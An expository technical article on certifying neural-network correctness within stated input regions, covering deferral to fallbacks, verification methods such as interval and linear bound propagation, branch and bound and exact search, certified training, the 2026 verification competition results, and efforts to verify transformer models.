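# Certified validity regions for learned components: proving correctness inside a stated boundary and deferring outside it

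## What it means to claim correctness only inside a region

A learned component is a part of a larger system whose behaviour comes from data rather than from hand-written rules. It is usually a neural network, a function with a few hundred to many billions of adjustable numbers, which a training procedure tunes until the outputs fit a set of examples. The network returns an output for any input of the right format, even one very unlike the examples, and training does not guarantee that the output is correct. The lack of a guarantee matters in an aircraft or a medical device, though hardly in a film recommender, and proving correctness for every possible input is usually infeasible. Engineers can instead claim correctness only for a defined set of inputs on which they can show it, and send every other input elsewhere.

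The arrangement has four parts. The component itself is a function $f$ that turns an input $x$ into an output $f(x)$. A specification states precisely what $f(x)$ must satisfy. The validity region $R$ is the set of inputs on which the makers claim that the component meets its specification. The fallback handles everything outside $R$, and it may be a table, a simpler controller, a slower exact method or a person. Together they form a system $F$:

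$$F(x)=\begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x\in R\\ \text{fallback}(x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Under the contract, the specification holds if the input lies in $R$; otherwise the component defers (or abstains), giving no answer and passing the input to the fallback. The contract doesn't cover how $f$ behaves outside $R$, where it may well be right most of the time, or whether the fallback is any good. The system must also be able to check at run time whether an input lies in $R$. This takes a few comparisons when $R$ is a list of sensor ranges, but it is much harder when $R$ is something like "images that resemble the training images".

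Aircraft collision-avoidance systems, for example, advise a pilot which way to turn or climb when another aircraft comes too close. One planned system looks up its advice in a table that takes more than two gigabytes even in a heavily reduced form, while a current flight computer may have 512 megabytes of memory. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to reproduce the tables of two simplified open-source versions, compared network and table at every entry, and stored the entries where the two disagreed in a much smaller table. Here $f$ is the set of networks, the specification is agreement with the full table, $R$ is the set of entries where they agree, and the small table is the fallback.

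A component with an empty validity region satisfies the contract by deferring on every input. A validity region should therefore be reported with its coverage, the share of inputs that the component answers itself. *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026) defines coverage as the probability that the system accepts an incoming input, and pairs it with risk, the average loss over accepted inputs. Both depend on which inputs arrive. In the best designs of Christensen and colleagues, the networks reproduce at least 97% of the table, but that figure weights all entries equally. Aircraft visit some entries more often than others, so the share of real encounters that the networks would answer could be higher or lower.

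### Balls and radii

For a component with a handful of inputs, the makers can write $R$ down as a range for each one. An image has thousands of inputs, and hardly anyone can state which combinations of pixel values count as a valid photograph. The usual way out is to describe the region as a neighbourhood of a known example. A ball is the set of all inputs within a fixed distance $\varepsilon$, the radius, of a centre $c$:

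$$B_p(c,\varepsilon)=\{x : \|x-c\|_p\le\varepsilon\}$$

The subscript $p$ names the measure of distance. Two are common, the Euclidean distance and the maximum-coordinate distance:

$$\|x-c\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-c_i)^2}\qquad\qquad \|x-c\|_\infty=\max_i |x_i-c_i|$$

A Euclidean ball is round, while a maximum-coordinate ball is a box in which each coordinate may change by up to $\varepsilon$ independently of the others.

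Papers on image classifiers often give the radius as 8/255. Digital images commonly store each colour value in 8 bits, as a whole number from 0 to 255, which software rescales to the interval from 0 to 1. One step is then 1/255 of the range, and Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) point out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that the storage format discards anything finer. With the maximum-coordinate distance, a radius of 8/255 lets every red, green and blue value of every pixel rise or fall by up to 8 steps, about 3% of the range. A 32 by 32 pixel colour image has 3,072 such values. Each has 17 permitted settings when it is away from the ends of the scale, so the box holds roughly $10^{3780}$ different images.

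The same radius of 8/255 allows far less change when measured in Euclidean distance. It permits a change of at most 8 steps in one value if the others stay fixed, or one step in each of 64 values. A Euclidean ball that contained the whole box would need a radius of about 1.74. Interpreting a radius therefore requires knowing the distance and the scaling. Both distances also measure changes in numbers rather than content, so shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel can alter many values by much more than 8 steps.

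The radius within which a claim holds differs from one centre to the next, even in the same network. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) examined a network for aircraft collision avoidance at five arbitrary inputs. Around three of them, the network's advice stayed the same out to a maximum-coordinate distance of 0.1, the largest tested. Around the other two, it changed somewhere between 0.025 and 0.05. The certified radius is the largest radius for which a given method has established the claim, and the true radius may be larger.

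### Unchanged, in agreement, or as specified

"Correct inside the region" can mean quite different things. Most of these claims fit a general form given in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), in which every input in a set $D_{in}$ produces an output in a set $D_{out}$. What such a claim means depends on where $D_{out}$ comes from.

In much of the research literature, the standard for correctness is the network's own output on a given input. The claim, usually called local robustness, is that every input in a ball centred on that input gets the same label. This is convenient because nobody needs to know the right label to state or prove it, but for the same reason the label may be wrong throughout the ball.

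A stronger claim is that the component's output agrees with a reference. Christensen and colleagues require the component to give the same advice as the lookup table for every state on the table's grid. This claim is possible only when a reference exists, and a component that satisfies it repeats any mistake in the reference.

Makers can also claim that the output satisfies a stated property, which someone has to write down from knowledge of the task. Katz and colleagues, for example, proved that if the intruder is near and approaches from the left, the network advises "strong right". The benchmarks in the annual competition for verification tools contain many more properties, described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026). For example, a network that finds records in a database must keep its prediction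 error within a bound, and one that sets video quality must produce a larger output when given a larger input. Such properties usually constrain only one aspect of the behaviour.

The work of Katz and colleagues shows that a failed check can reveal a fault in either the network or the specification. One property stated that, with a large vertical separation and a previous advice of "weak left", the network would either repeat that advice or report no conflict. The researchers found an input that violated this property, and on that input the network also disagreed with the lookup table it was supposed to replace. They treated this as a defect and planned to retrain the network. Another property stated that "clear of conflict" would never get the worst score when the intruder was far away and much slower. It failed on 35 networks. The researchers then decided the behaviour was acceptable, because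 the networks had a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice, which can keep a warning going even when the intruder is far away. The specification was wrong in that case, so a proof that the networks met it would have had little value.

### Sound, complete and "unknown"

A verifier is a program that tries to prove a claim about a network for every input in a region. It returns true, false (ideally with an input that violates the claim) or unknown. A verifier is sound if it never returns true for a false claim. It is complete if, given enough time, it always returns true or false.

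Soundness and completeness are each easy to achieve alone. A program that answers "unknown" to everything is sound. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) observe in *No Soundness in the Real World* that a search for bad inputs that reports "true" whenever it finds none will never miss a true claim, but its "true" is not a proof. Soundness matters more for safety, and the competition's scoring reflects this. A correct verdict earns 10 points, "unknown" or a timeout earns nothing, and a wrong verdict loses 150.

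Verifiers commonly return "unknown" for two reasons. Many sound verifiers calculate with bounds that enclose the network's true outputs, and *FAME* (2026) notes that these bounds can be too loose to prove a true property. Complete methods can instead run out of time. Katz and colleagues' method is complete in theory, but it proved one property for 41 networks and timed out on 4 others.

When a verifier cannot determine whether a component is correct on some inputs, a component that can defer treats those inputs as lying outside $R$. This reduces coverage but leaves the contract intact. Christensen and colleagues describe an earlier version of the aviation design that divided a reduced input space into 304,000 boxes and ran verifiers on each. The design used the fallback for any box where the verifiers could not confirm that the network agreed with the table, whether or not the network was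 actually wrong there.

A system that defers outside its certified region may defer on many inputs it could have handled correctly. Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Edits*, edited a small language-model-style network to remove one skill, and proved the skill absent within a radius of 0.0091. Their attacks first revived it at 0.03, so the true radius lies somewhere between the two. A system that relied on the proof would defer throughout that band, even where the skill was still absent.

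### Cutting regions down and joining them

A certificate is a checkable proof, or a statistical bound with a stated error probability, that a claim holds on a region. Uddin and colleagues derive two rules for proofs from the words "for every". If a claim holds for every input in $R$, it holds for every input in any subset of $R$. If it holds for every input in $R_1$ and every input in $R_2$, it holds for every input in their union. The largest region that a proof could certify is therefore the set of all inputs on which the claim is true, and this set contains every region certified by proof.

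The subset rule lets an operator narrow the conditions of use without a new proof. It also lets a certificate for one distance measure apply to another. No single coordinate can differ by more than the Euclidean distance, so a certificate for the 8/255 box also covers the Euclidean ball of radius 8/255. Verifiers routinely use the union rule when they split a difficult region into pieces, prove each piece safe, and conclude that the whole region is safe. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) states this step as a theorem.

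The pieces do have to fill the region. Balls around ten thousand test images certify ten thousand balls, and the space between them stays uncertified. The claim also has to be the same on each piece. If one ball is certified to keep the label "cat" and another the label "dog", the joint claim is only that each input gets the label of its own centre. (Two such balls cannot overlap, since a shared input would need both labels.)

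When statistical certificates are combined, their error probabilities can add up. If a hundred certificates each have a 0.1% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false may be as high as 10%. A bound on the average error over $R$ also may not hold on a subset of $R$. A component with a 1% error rate over $R$ could make all its errors in a part of $R$ that receives 1% of the inputs, and so be wrong on every input there.

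### Proved, measured and declared

Makers can draw a boundary on very different grounds, the weakest of which is declaration. An operational design domain lists the operating conditions the maker says the system is designed for. In the horizontal version of the aviation example, the intruder is at most 56,000 feet away and both aircraft fly at 200 feet per second. Such a list defines the component's intended use but contains no evidence that the component works under those conditions.

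Testing provides evidence by measuring the success rate on sampled inputs. Developers of earlier collision-avoidance logic ran 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues judged this insufficient for a neural network because faults can occur between the tested points. Uddin and colleagues proved that such faults can escape any finite set of tests. Any such set leaves a gap along an input coordinate, and three artificial neurons are enough to build a tent-shaped bump that fits inside the gap and is exactly zero at every test point. Networks with and without the bump then pass the same tests, so no fixed testing procedure that uses only outputs can tell them apart, even if it picks each test based on earlier results.

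Ordinary training can also produce such faults, without sabotage. Among 160 small networks with four or five inputs, Uddin and colleagues found three in which ordinary training had left a pocket of inputs where the supposedly removed skill survived. Each network had passed a full grid of tests and 1,000 random ones. Two million further random inputs also missed the pockets, which implies, at 95% confidence, that they fill less than 1.5 millionths of the input space. A verifier found an input inside each pocket.

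Random sampling is a poor guide to what a deliberate search can find. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, yet a network still labeled about half correctly. Changes about a sixteenth as strong, chosen to mislead a particular network, made it mislabel the digits every time.

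A proof over the region closes these gaps for the claim it covers. If the number of inputs is finite, testing all of them is a proof. Christensen and colleagues take this approach, checking more than four million grid points for each of their vertical-avoidance networks. However, real aircraft also fly between the grid points, where the check does not apply. The older design with boxes did cover continuous regions.

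### Origins

The idea of a classifier that may decline to answer is much older than the proofs. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, trace the field to separate 1970 papers by Chow and Hellman. Under Chow's rule, a classifier answers only when the most probable class is probable enough. *Active learning algorithm through the lens of rejection arguments* (2022) credits Chow with introducing the reject option in 1957. Researchers became interested in balls around an input when they discovered adversarial examples, inputs with tiny changes that make a network err. Szegedy and colleagues named them in 2013, and a year later Goodfellow and colleagues showed how to produce them quickly within a box that limits the change to each coordinate. Tools that could prove the absence of such inputs followed. Before 2017, dedicated verifiers could handle at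 most about 20 hidden neurons or, like the one in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2016), needed time that grew exponentially with the number of features. Katz and colleagues then proved properties of networks with 300 neurons each. The 2026 competition's test problems included an image classifier with 138 million parameters.

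## Proving a property for every input in a ball

In exact arithmetic, a ball of any positive radius contains infinitely many inputs, so verifiers calculate with whole sets of inputs rather than checking them one at a time. The methods differ in how much information they lose, and a network with two neurons is enough to show the difference.

Both neurons are of the commonest type, the rectified linear unit, which passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero: $\text{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z)$. The network computes

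$$m(x_1,x_2)=\text{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)+\text{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)-1$$

Here the margin $m$ is the score of the network's chosen label minus the highest score among the other labels. The label stays the same as long as $m$ is positive. The centre is $(1,0)$, where $m=1+1-1=1$. In a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ under the maximum-coordinate distance, $x_1$ ranges from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$ and $x_2$ from $-\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$.

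This example can be solved by hand. Since $\text{ReLU}(z)$ is never less than $z$, the margin $m$ is at least $(x_1+x_2)+(x_1-x_2)-1=2x_1-1$. Inside the ball, $x_1$ is at least $1-\varepsilon$, so $m\ge 1-2\varepsilon$, which is positive for every radius $\varepsilon$ below 0.5. The margin is exactly zero at $(0.5,0)$, so the true radius is 0.5.

### Interval bounds

The cheapest method, interval bound propagation, pushes a range of values forward through the network one operation at a time. At radius 0.4, $x_1$ lies in $[0.6,1.4]$ and $x_2$ in $[-0.4,0.4]$. The sum $x_1+x_2$ then lies in $[0.2,1.8]$, and so does the difference $x_1-x_2$. Neither range includes negative numbers, so the ReLUs change nothing. Adding the two lower ends and subtracting one gives

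$$m\ge 0.2+0.2-1=-0.6$$

The true minimum is 0.2, so the claim holds, but the verifier has to return "unknown". For any radius $\varepsilon$ up to 0.5, the same steps give $m\ge 1-4\varepsilon$, which is positive only when $\varepsilon<0.25$, so intervals certify half of the true radius.

The method loses precision when it adds the two neurons. The sum in one neuron reaches 0.2 only if $x_2=-0.4$, and the difference in the other reaches 0.2 only if $x_2=0.4$. No input satisfies both conditions, but the intervals don't record which input produced each endpoint. In deeper networks, this happens at every layer.

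### Linear bounds

Linear bound propagation passes formulas through the network instead of numbers, so that dependence on a shared input can cancel. CROWN is the best-known version, and Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, set out the steps. The only obstacle in a ReLU network is the bend at zero. If a neuron's input $z$ lies between $l$ and $u$, there are three cases:

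- If $l\ge 0$, the neuron is always on, and its output is exactly $z$.
- If $u\le 0$, it is always off, and its output is exactly 0.
- If $l<0<u$, its output lies between two straight lines, $\alpha z\le\text{ReLU}(z)\le\frac{u(z-l)}{u-l}$, where the verifier may pick any slope $\alpha$ from 0 to 1.

The verifier starts from the output and works backwards. It replaces each neuron by a line, choosing the lower line where the neuron's coefficient is positive and the upper line where it is negative. It then substitutes the formula for the layer before, and repeats these steps until only the inputs remain. The result is a bound of the form $m\ge a_1x_1+a_2x_2+b$. The verifier minimizes this bound over a box by taking the lower end of each input with a positive coefficient and the upper end of each input with a negative one. The whole pass takes about as much computation as one gradient in training.

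In the example at radius 0.4, both neurons have inputs in $[0.2,1.8]$, so both are always on. Substitution gives $m=(x_1+x_2)+(x_1-x_2)-1=2x_1-1$. The $x_2$ terms cancel, and the minimum is $2\times0.6-1=0.2$, the true value. The same cancellation works at every radius below 0.5, so linear bounds certify the full radius.

The lines do not always give exact bounds. At radius 0.6 each neuron's input lies in $[-0.2,2.2]$, so the verifier has to use the lines. To bound $m$ from above, it adds the upper lines to get $\frac{2.2}{2.4}(2x_1+0.4)$, which is 3.3 at $x_1=1.6$, so $m\le2.3$. The true maximum is 2.2, and intervals give 3.4. The lower bound depends on the choice of slope. At the same radius, a slope of 1 in both neurons gives the correct minimum, $-0.2$, whereas a slope of 0 gives $-1$. An extension called α-CROWN tunes the slopes automatically to raise the lower bound.

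### Cutting the ball into pieces

If a bound is too low to prove the property, the verifier can cut the ball into smaller boxes, bound each one and apply the union rule. Repeating this on any box whose bound is still too low is called branch and bound.

Interval bounds failed at radius 0.4. Now cut the range of $x_2$, which is 0.8 wide, into equal slices of width $w$. On the slice from $s$ to $s+w$, the sum $x_1+x_2$ is at least $0.6+s$ and the difference $x_1-x_2$ is at least $0.6-s-w$. The position $s$ cancels, and every slice gets the same bound:

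$$m\ge(0.6+s)+(0.6-s-w)-1=0.2-w$$

| Slices | Width $w$ | Interval bound on $m$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | −0.6 |
| 2 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Four slices are not enough, because the claim needs a margin above zero. Eight slices prove it. (Five equal slices would also do, but verifiers normally halve.)

The direction of the cut matters. If $x_1$ is sliced instead, the bound on the slice that starts at 0.6 stays at $-0.6$ however thin the slices are. A simple rule is to halve the longest side of the box. Li and colleagues usually prefer to multiply each side's length by the size of its coefficient in the linear bound and halve the side with the largest product.

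Proofs also take more computation as the ball's radius approaches the true radius. A proof for a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ needs more than $2\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$ slices. With halving, it needs 8 slices at radius 0.4, 64 at 0.49 and 512 at 0.499.

Splitting the input region is easy when a network has two inputs, but halving the range of every value in a small colour photograph just once would produce $2^{3072}$ boxes. For larger networks, verifiers therefore split on neurons. They assume that a neuron is on in one branch and off in the other, which makes the neuron's formula exact in each. Once every neuron's state is fixed, the network is linear on the remaining input region, and the verifier can determine whether the property holds there.

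In the pipeline of Li and colleagues, the verifier starts with an attack, following the slope of $m$ downhill inside the ball to look for a violation. In the example, this search lowers $x_1$ and, at radius 0.5, reaches a point where $m=0$, which refutes the claim. If the attack fails, the verifier tries a single pass of linear bounds before branching. A graphics processor can bound tens of thousands of boxes at the same time.

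### Exact search

Another approach uses a general-purpose solver to search for a counterexample. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver decides whether a list of logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold at once. Here the conditions are that the input lies in the ball, that $m\le0$, and that each neuron is either on or off.

At radius 0.4, the solver can prove the claim by ruling out every case that could contain a counterexample. The first neuron is off only if $x_1+x_2\le0$, but the sum is at least 0.2 throughout this ball. The second neuron cannot be off either, for the same reason. With both on, $m\le0$ requires $x_1\le0.5$, but every point in the ball has $x_1\ge0.6$. At radius 0.5, the last case has a solution, $(0.5,0)$, which the solver returns as a counterexample.

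Two neurons have four on-off combinations, and 300 neurons have about $10^{90}$. Solvers avoid listing them all. Reluplex, the method of Katz and colleagues, considers a neuron's on and off cases separately only when necessary. The more recent NeuralSAT derives a rule from each contradiction it finds, which excludes other combinations with the same flaw. The problem is NP-complete, so in the worst case the running time of every known algorithm still grows faster than any polynomial in the problem's size.

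Mixed-integer programming expresses the same choice with a variable $a$ that must be 0 or 1. For a neuron with input $z$ between $l<0$ and $u>0$ and output $y$, the conditions are

$$y\ge0,\qquad y\ge z,\qquad y\le ua,\qquad y\le z-l(1-a)$$

They force $y=z$ if $a=1$ and $y=0$ if $a=0$. An optimiser can then minimise $m$ over the ball. It can also find the input nearest to the centre among all those with $m\le0$. *LEVIS* (Chehade, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses this second approach. In the example, the nearest such input is $(0.5,0)$, at distance 0.5, so a single optimisation gives the true radius.

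### Dividing the margin by a Lipschitz constant

A radius can also come from one division. A function has Lipschitz constant $L$ if its value never changes by more than $L$ times the distance moved:

$$|m(x)-m(y)|\le L\,\|x-y\|_\infty$$

A margin of $m(c)$ at the centre therefore cannot fall to zero within a distance of less than

$$r=\frac{m(c)}{L}$$

When both neurons are on, $m=2x_1-1$, so moving $x_1$ by $\varepsilon$ changes $m$ by $2\varepsilon$. When only one is on, $m$ is $x_1+x_2-1$ or $x_1-x_2-1$, and moving both inputs by $\varepsilon$ changes it by at most $2\varepsilon$. When both are off, $m$ is constant. The exact constant is therefore 2, and the certified radius is $1/2=0.5$.

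Exact constants are hard to compute for large networks. A common shortcut is to multiply the norms of the layers, where a layer's norm is the most it can amplify a change. In the first layer, moving both inputs by $\varepsilon$ can change a neuron's input by $2\varepsilon$, so the norm is 2. A ReLU never enlarges a change. The output adds two neurons, so its norm is also 2. The product is 4, and the radius shrinks to $1/4=0.25$. Like interval bounds, this shortcut overestimates the change because it assumes that both neurons can reach their worst change at once.

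Chehade and colleagues compared the radius certified by the product of norms with the radius found by exact search, using small networks that predict how electricity should flow through a power grid. For the maximum-coordinate distance, the product of norms gave a radius of 4.52 and exact search gave 16.24. For the Euclidean distance, the radii were 12.88 and 28.12.

Even an exact constant can give a poor radius. It gave a good one in the example because $m$ falls at its steepest rate all the way from the centre to the nearest violation. In a network, a single steep patch shrinks the certified radius everywhere, even at centres far from the patch. The method is fast, though, because once $L$ is known, each new input gets a radius from its own margin without running a verifier again.

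### Searching for a radius, and LEVIS

Most verifiers return yes or no for a given ball, so finding a radius takes repeated runs. By the subset rule, a proof for one ball covers every smaller ball with the same centre, so a binary search works. In the example, the search starts with a bracket of 0 to 1. With linear bounds, the verifier refutes 0.5, then proves 0.25, 0.375 and 0.4375, and the search converges to 0.5. Ten runs narrow the bracket to about a thousandth. With intervals, the same search converges to 0.25.

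An attack can give an upper bound on the true radius, because the radius can't exceed the distance of any violation the attack finds. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, combined verification with attacks to bound an output error rather than an input radius. They used a halving search to find the smallest error bound their verifier could prove, and attacks to find the largest error they could provoke. The true worst-case error lies between the two.

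LEVIS computes the nearest violation directly instead of using the halving search, and most of the paper is about what to do after that. The centre is usually an arbitrary data point, and a better centre may allow a much larger ball. For example, if the two-neuron network's inputs are limited to $x_1\le2.5$, the radius is 0.5 around $(1,0)$ but 1 around $(1.5,0)$.

The variant LEVIS-α searches for such a centre. It finds the nearest violation, then violations in perpendicular directions and on opposite sides, and moves the centre to the average of these points. It repeats these steps until the radius stops changing. Chehade and colleagues prove that, in a bounded region, the process converges to a ball that touches the boundary at two or more nearly opposite points. The ball is therefore well centred, though not necessarily the largest possible. On the power-grid task, its radius was 3 to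 9 times the radius obtained with a fixed centre or a Lipschitz bound.

LEVIS-β covers a region with many balls. From the centre of each ball, it picks a direction, finds the first violation in that direction, and places the next centre on the same line, just inside the ball's surface. If an earlier ball already covers that point, the algorithm moves it towards the violation until it is outside. The new centre is safe because it lies between a safe centre and the first violation on that line. LEVIS-β uses the maximum-coordinate distance, which makes the balls boxes, because boxes leave smaller gaps than round balls.

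Most balls in the resulting collections were small, especially near the boundary. On networks that classify handwritten digits, most radii were below 0.07. The distributions of radii do not show how much of the true region the balls cover, and in high dimensions the share is probably tiny. A digit image has 784 pixels, so halving a box's radius reduces its volume to $2^{-784}$, or about $10^{-236}$, of the original.

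The researchers also built a faster solver for networks with more neurons. It writes each neuron's input as $p-q$ and its output as $p$, where neither number may be negative and at least one must be zero. A continuous optimiser handles this condition approximately, so the slower integer search only has to determine the states of neurons for which both numbers are zero. On a network with 894 neurons, this cut the time from 10.48 to 1.34 seconds for digits and from 17.47 to 5.96 seconds for small photographs. The solver is guaranteed to find the nearest violation only if the other neurons keep the states that the continuous optimiser found. If a nearer violation exists, the reported radius is too large. The measured errors were small (0.004 and 0.0009), but the radius needs a separate check before it counts as a proof.

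### Training networks that are easier to prove

Developers can also train the network so that quickly computed bounds are enough to prove the property. Certified training uses a pessimistic estimate of the error over the whole ball around each example, whereas ordinary training measures the error only at the example itself. This estimate combines the lower bound on the correct label's score with the upper bounds on the other labels' scores. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce the estimate, which improves the bounds.

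The two-neuron network shows how certified training can make a network easier to verify but less accurate. The simpler function $2\,\text{ReLU}(x_1)-1$ has the same margin as the original network at every point of the ball when the radius is at most 0.5, and interval bounds certify it up to that radius, so certified training would favour it. But at $(0,2)$ the original network has a margin of 1 and the simpler function has a margin of $-1$, so if the original was right there, the simpler function is wrong.

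Ladner and colleagues report current figures for the standard and certified accuracy of six image classifiers trained with MTL-IBP. Standard accuracy is the share of test images that the network labels correctly. Certified accuracy is the share that it labels correctly and for which there is a proof that the label stays the same throughout the ball. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes, and TinyImageNet is a harder set with 200 classes.

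| Images and radius | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

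Ordinarily trained classifiers have exceeded 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for years, but many of them use larger or different designs, so certified training does not account for the whole accuracy gap. With the design fixed, which makes the comparison fairer, raising the radius from 2/255 to 8/255 lowers the CNN-7 network's standard accuracy by 26 percentage points. At 8/255, its label is both correct and provably stable for only about one image in three.

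The wide network at 2/255 may be more robust than the narrower one, but nobody has been able to prove it because of timeouts. Its certified accuracy is lower, though the verifier ran out of its 1,000 seconds on 14.33% of the images. If all of those labels were in fact stable, its certified accuracy would be 74.61%, above the 72.62% that the narrower network could reach on the same assumption.

### What verifiers could prove in 2026

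The annual competition for verification tools gives the broadest measure of progress. In July 2026 the organisers ran 13 tools on rented machines of equal cost. Each test instance combined a network, a property and a time limit. The teams voted on the benchmarks, and those supported by at least half entered the regular track, which had 24 benchmarks with 467 networks and 3,373 instances. Six other benchmarks, with 245 instances, formed an extended track.

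The organisers deduct penalties for wrong verdicts, then rescale the points on each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100. The maximum for the regular track is therefore 2,400. If tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply an input that demonstrates it, and the organisers run the network on that input.

| Tool | Score | Solved | Of these, proved true | Wrong or unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
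| α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 3,108 | 1,947 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1813.6 | 2,679 | 1,586 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 2,637 | 1,639 | 94 |
| NNV | 1149.5 | 1,991 | 1,028 | 0 |
| CORA | 1055.5 | 1,776 | 878 | 1 |
| Bright | 1000.5 | 2,048 | 1,026 | 0 |
| n2v | 984.5 | 1,677 | 632 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 544 | 14 |
| ACT | 650.3 | 1,558 | 799 | 10 |
| nnenum | 489.3 | 1,378 | 683 | 58 |
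| SobolBox | 450.8 | 559 | 204 | 2 |
| Agate | 0 | 254 | 254 | 955 |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound and solved 94% of the instances. It also won the extended track, with the maximum score of 600. Vibecheck came second in both. Developers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool.

SuperSimple shows how much of this success depends on branching. It omits branching by design, running an attack, then computing linear bounds, and then stopping. It found 1,007 violations, close to the winner's 1,182, but only 544 proofs. On the image-classifier benchmarks CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, it proved nothing, while α,β-CROWN proved 127 and 139 instances. Part of the difference may come from hardware, since SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor.

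The winner left 208 instances without a verdict. If we count the best tool's result on each benchmark, 130 remain open, mostly on image classifiers: 40 on CIFAR-100, 28 on a benchmark with very short time limits, and 22 each on TinyImageNet and on the networks from certified training. The figure of 130 depends on a surprising result from ACT, which reported proofs for all 200 instances of a benchmark of small vision transformers, where no other tool reported more than 123. The organisers can detect a false proof only if another tool finds a violation, and ACT gave 10 penalised verdicts on other benchmarks. Without ACT's result on the vision transformers, 207 instances remain open.

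A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. α,β-CROWN solved all 18 instances of the largest one but failed to solve 77 instances of vision transformers with at most 76,000 parameters. The size of the region matters at least as much as the parameter count. Three tools solved 99 of 100 instances on one benchmark for indoor robots, but its regions cover only small camera movements, such as a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre.

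The penalised verdicts have various causes. Agate's 955 penalties followed a last-minute bug that corrupted the inputs it supplied as evidence of violations. NeuralSAT received 86 of its 94 penalties on one benchmark. It still finished fourth because a benchmark's score cannot fall below zero. The winner's only error was on a test its own team had designed to catch unsound verifiers, using violations hidden from the usual attacks.

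A tool can receive few penalties and still be unsound. SobolBox, which received only two, estimates the range of outputs from samples, and its developer describes its "true" verdicts as high-confidence but unsound. NNV and n2v can fall back on statistical methods whose guarantees hold only with a stated probability. A maker who bases a validity region on a verifier's output therefore needs to know which method produced each verdict. The organisers eventually want to require proofs that others can check.

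### Transformers and language models

Transformers, the design behind today's language models, are harder to bound than the networks above. Their attention step computes weights that determine how much each word draws on every other word. This requires multiplying two quantities that both depend on the input, and bounds on products loosen quickly. The weights also sum to one, a constraint that simple bounds leave out.

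*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example with three weights that sum to 1 and lie in $[0.5,0.7]$, $[0.3,0.5]$ and $[0.2,0.4]$. The intervals alone don't prove that the first weight is the largest, because the first and second could both equal 0.5. But since the weights sum to 1, and the first is at least 0.5 and the third at least 0.2, the second is at most 0.3, and the first is the largest by at least 0.2.

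Zhang and colleagues used methods that track such dependencies to certify parts of the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. They examined attention heads, which each compute one set of attention weights. For one head in the first layer, they proved on 95% of 60 prompts that the word receiving the most attention stays the same within a radius of 0.001. For another head, to which earlier research had assigned the same role, they proved this on 1.7% of the prompts at a radius of 0.0005.

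These balls lie in the space of embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens (words or parts of words) inside the model. By the researchers' calibration, radii of 0.001 to 0.002 are 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest different token, so a ball of that size contains no other sentence that a user could type.

The results for deeper layers and for the model's final output are also weaker than proofs, because they rely on an estimate of the approximation error. The researchers obtained this estimate by sampling and then multiplied it by a safety factor, which was 2 for GPT-2. Attacks found no counterexample in 450 trials, but this doesn't prove that none exists. On a 355-million-parameter version, the method certified 41.1% of cases, while attacks failed to break 90.9%. Each sample took about 45 minutes.

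Memory is a further limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) point out in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* that standard implementations of interval and linear bounds keep all the weights and bound coefficients on one processor. They adapted techniques from the training of large models to spread this load over several processors. The NeuralSAT team is working on larger GPT models under the name ZonoGPT.

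One way to reduce the problem is to verify only a small component. In the competition benchmark safeNLP, a language model has turned each sentence into an embedding, a list of 30 numbers, and tools try to verify a 4,000-parameter classifier that reads these embeddings. In one of the benchmark's two tasks, the classifier must recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. Each region is a box around the embeddings of a sentence's paraphrases. The two best tools proved or disproved the claim in all 1,080 instances, and 662 of the claims were false. The proofs cover only the classifier, not the language model that produces its inputs.

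Researchers can also verify a large model block by block. Ladner and Althoff did this for GPT-2 to check sparse, more readable networks that are trained to stand in for parts of the model. At each layer, they proved a limit on how far the stand-in's output can differ from the original's. Training that took the verifier's bounds into account cut the proven limit by about 90% at one layer. But they built each layer's input region from sampled internal states, so they have not proved that every perturbed sentence stays inside it. To connect the blocks, the possible outputs of each would have to fit inside the input region of the next, and at the sixth layer the region was about five times too small.

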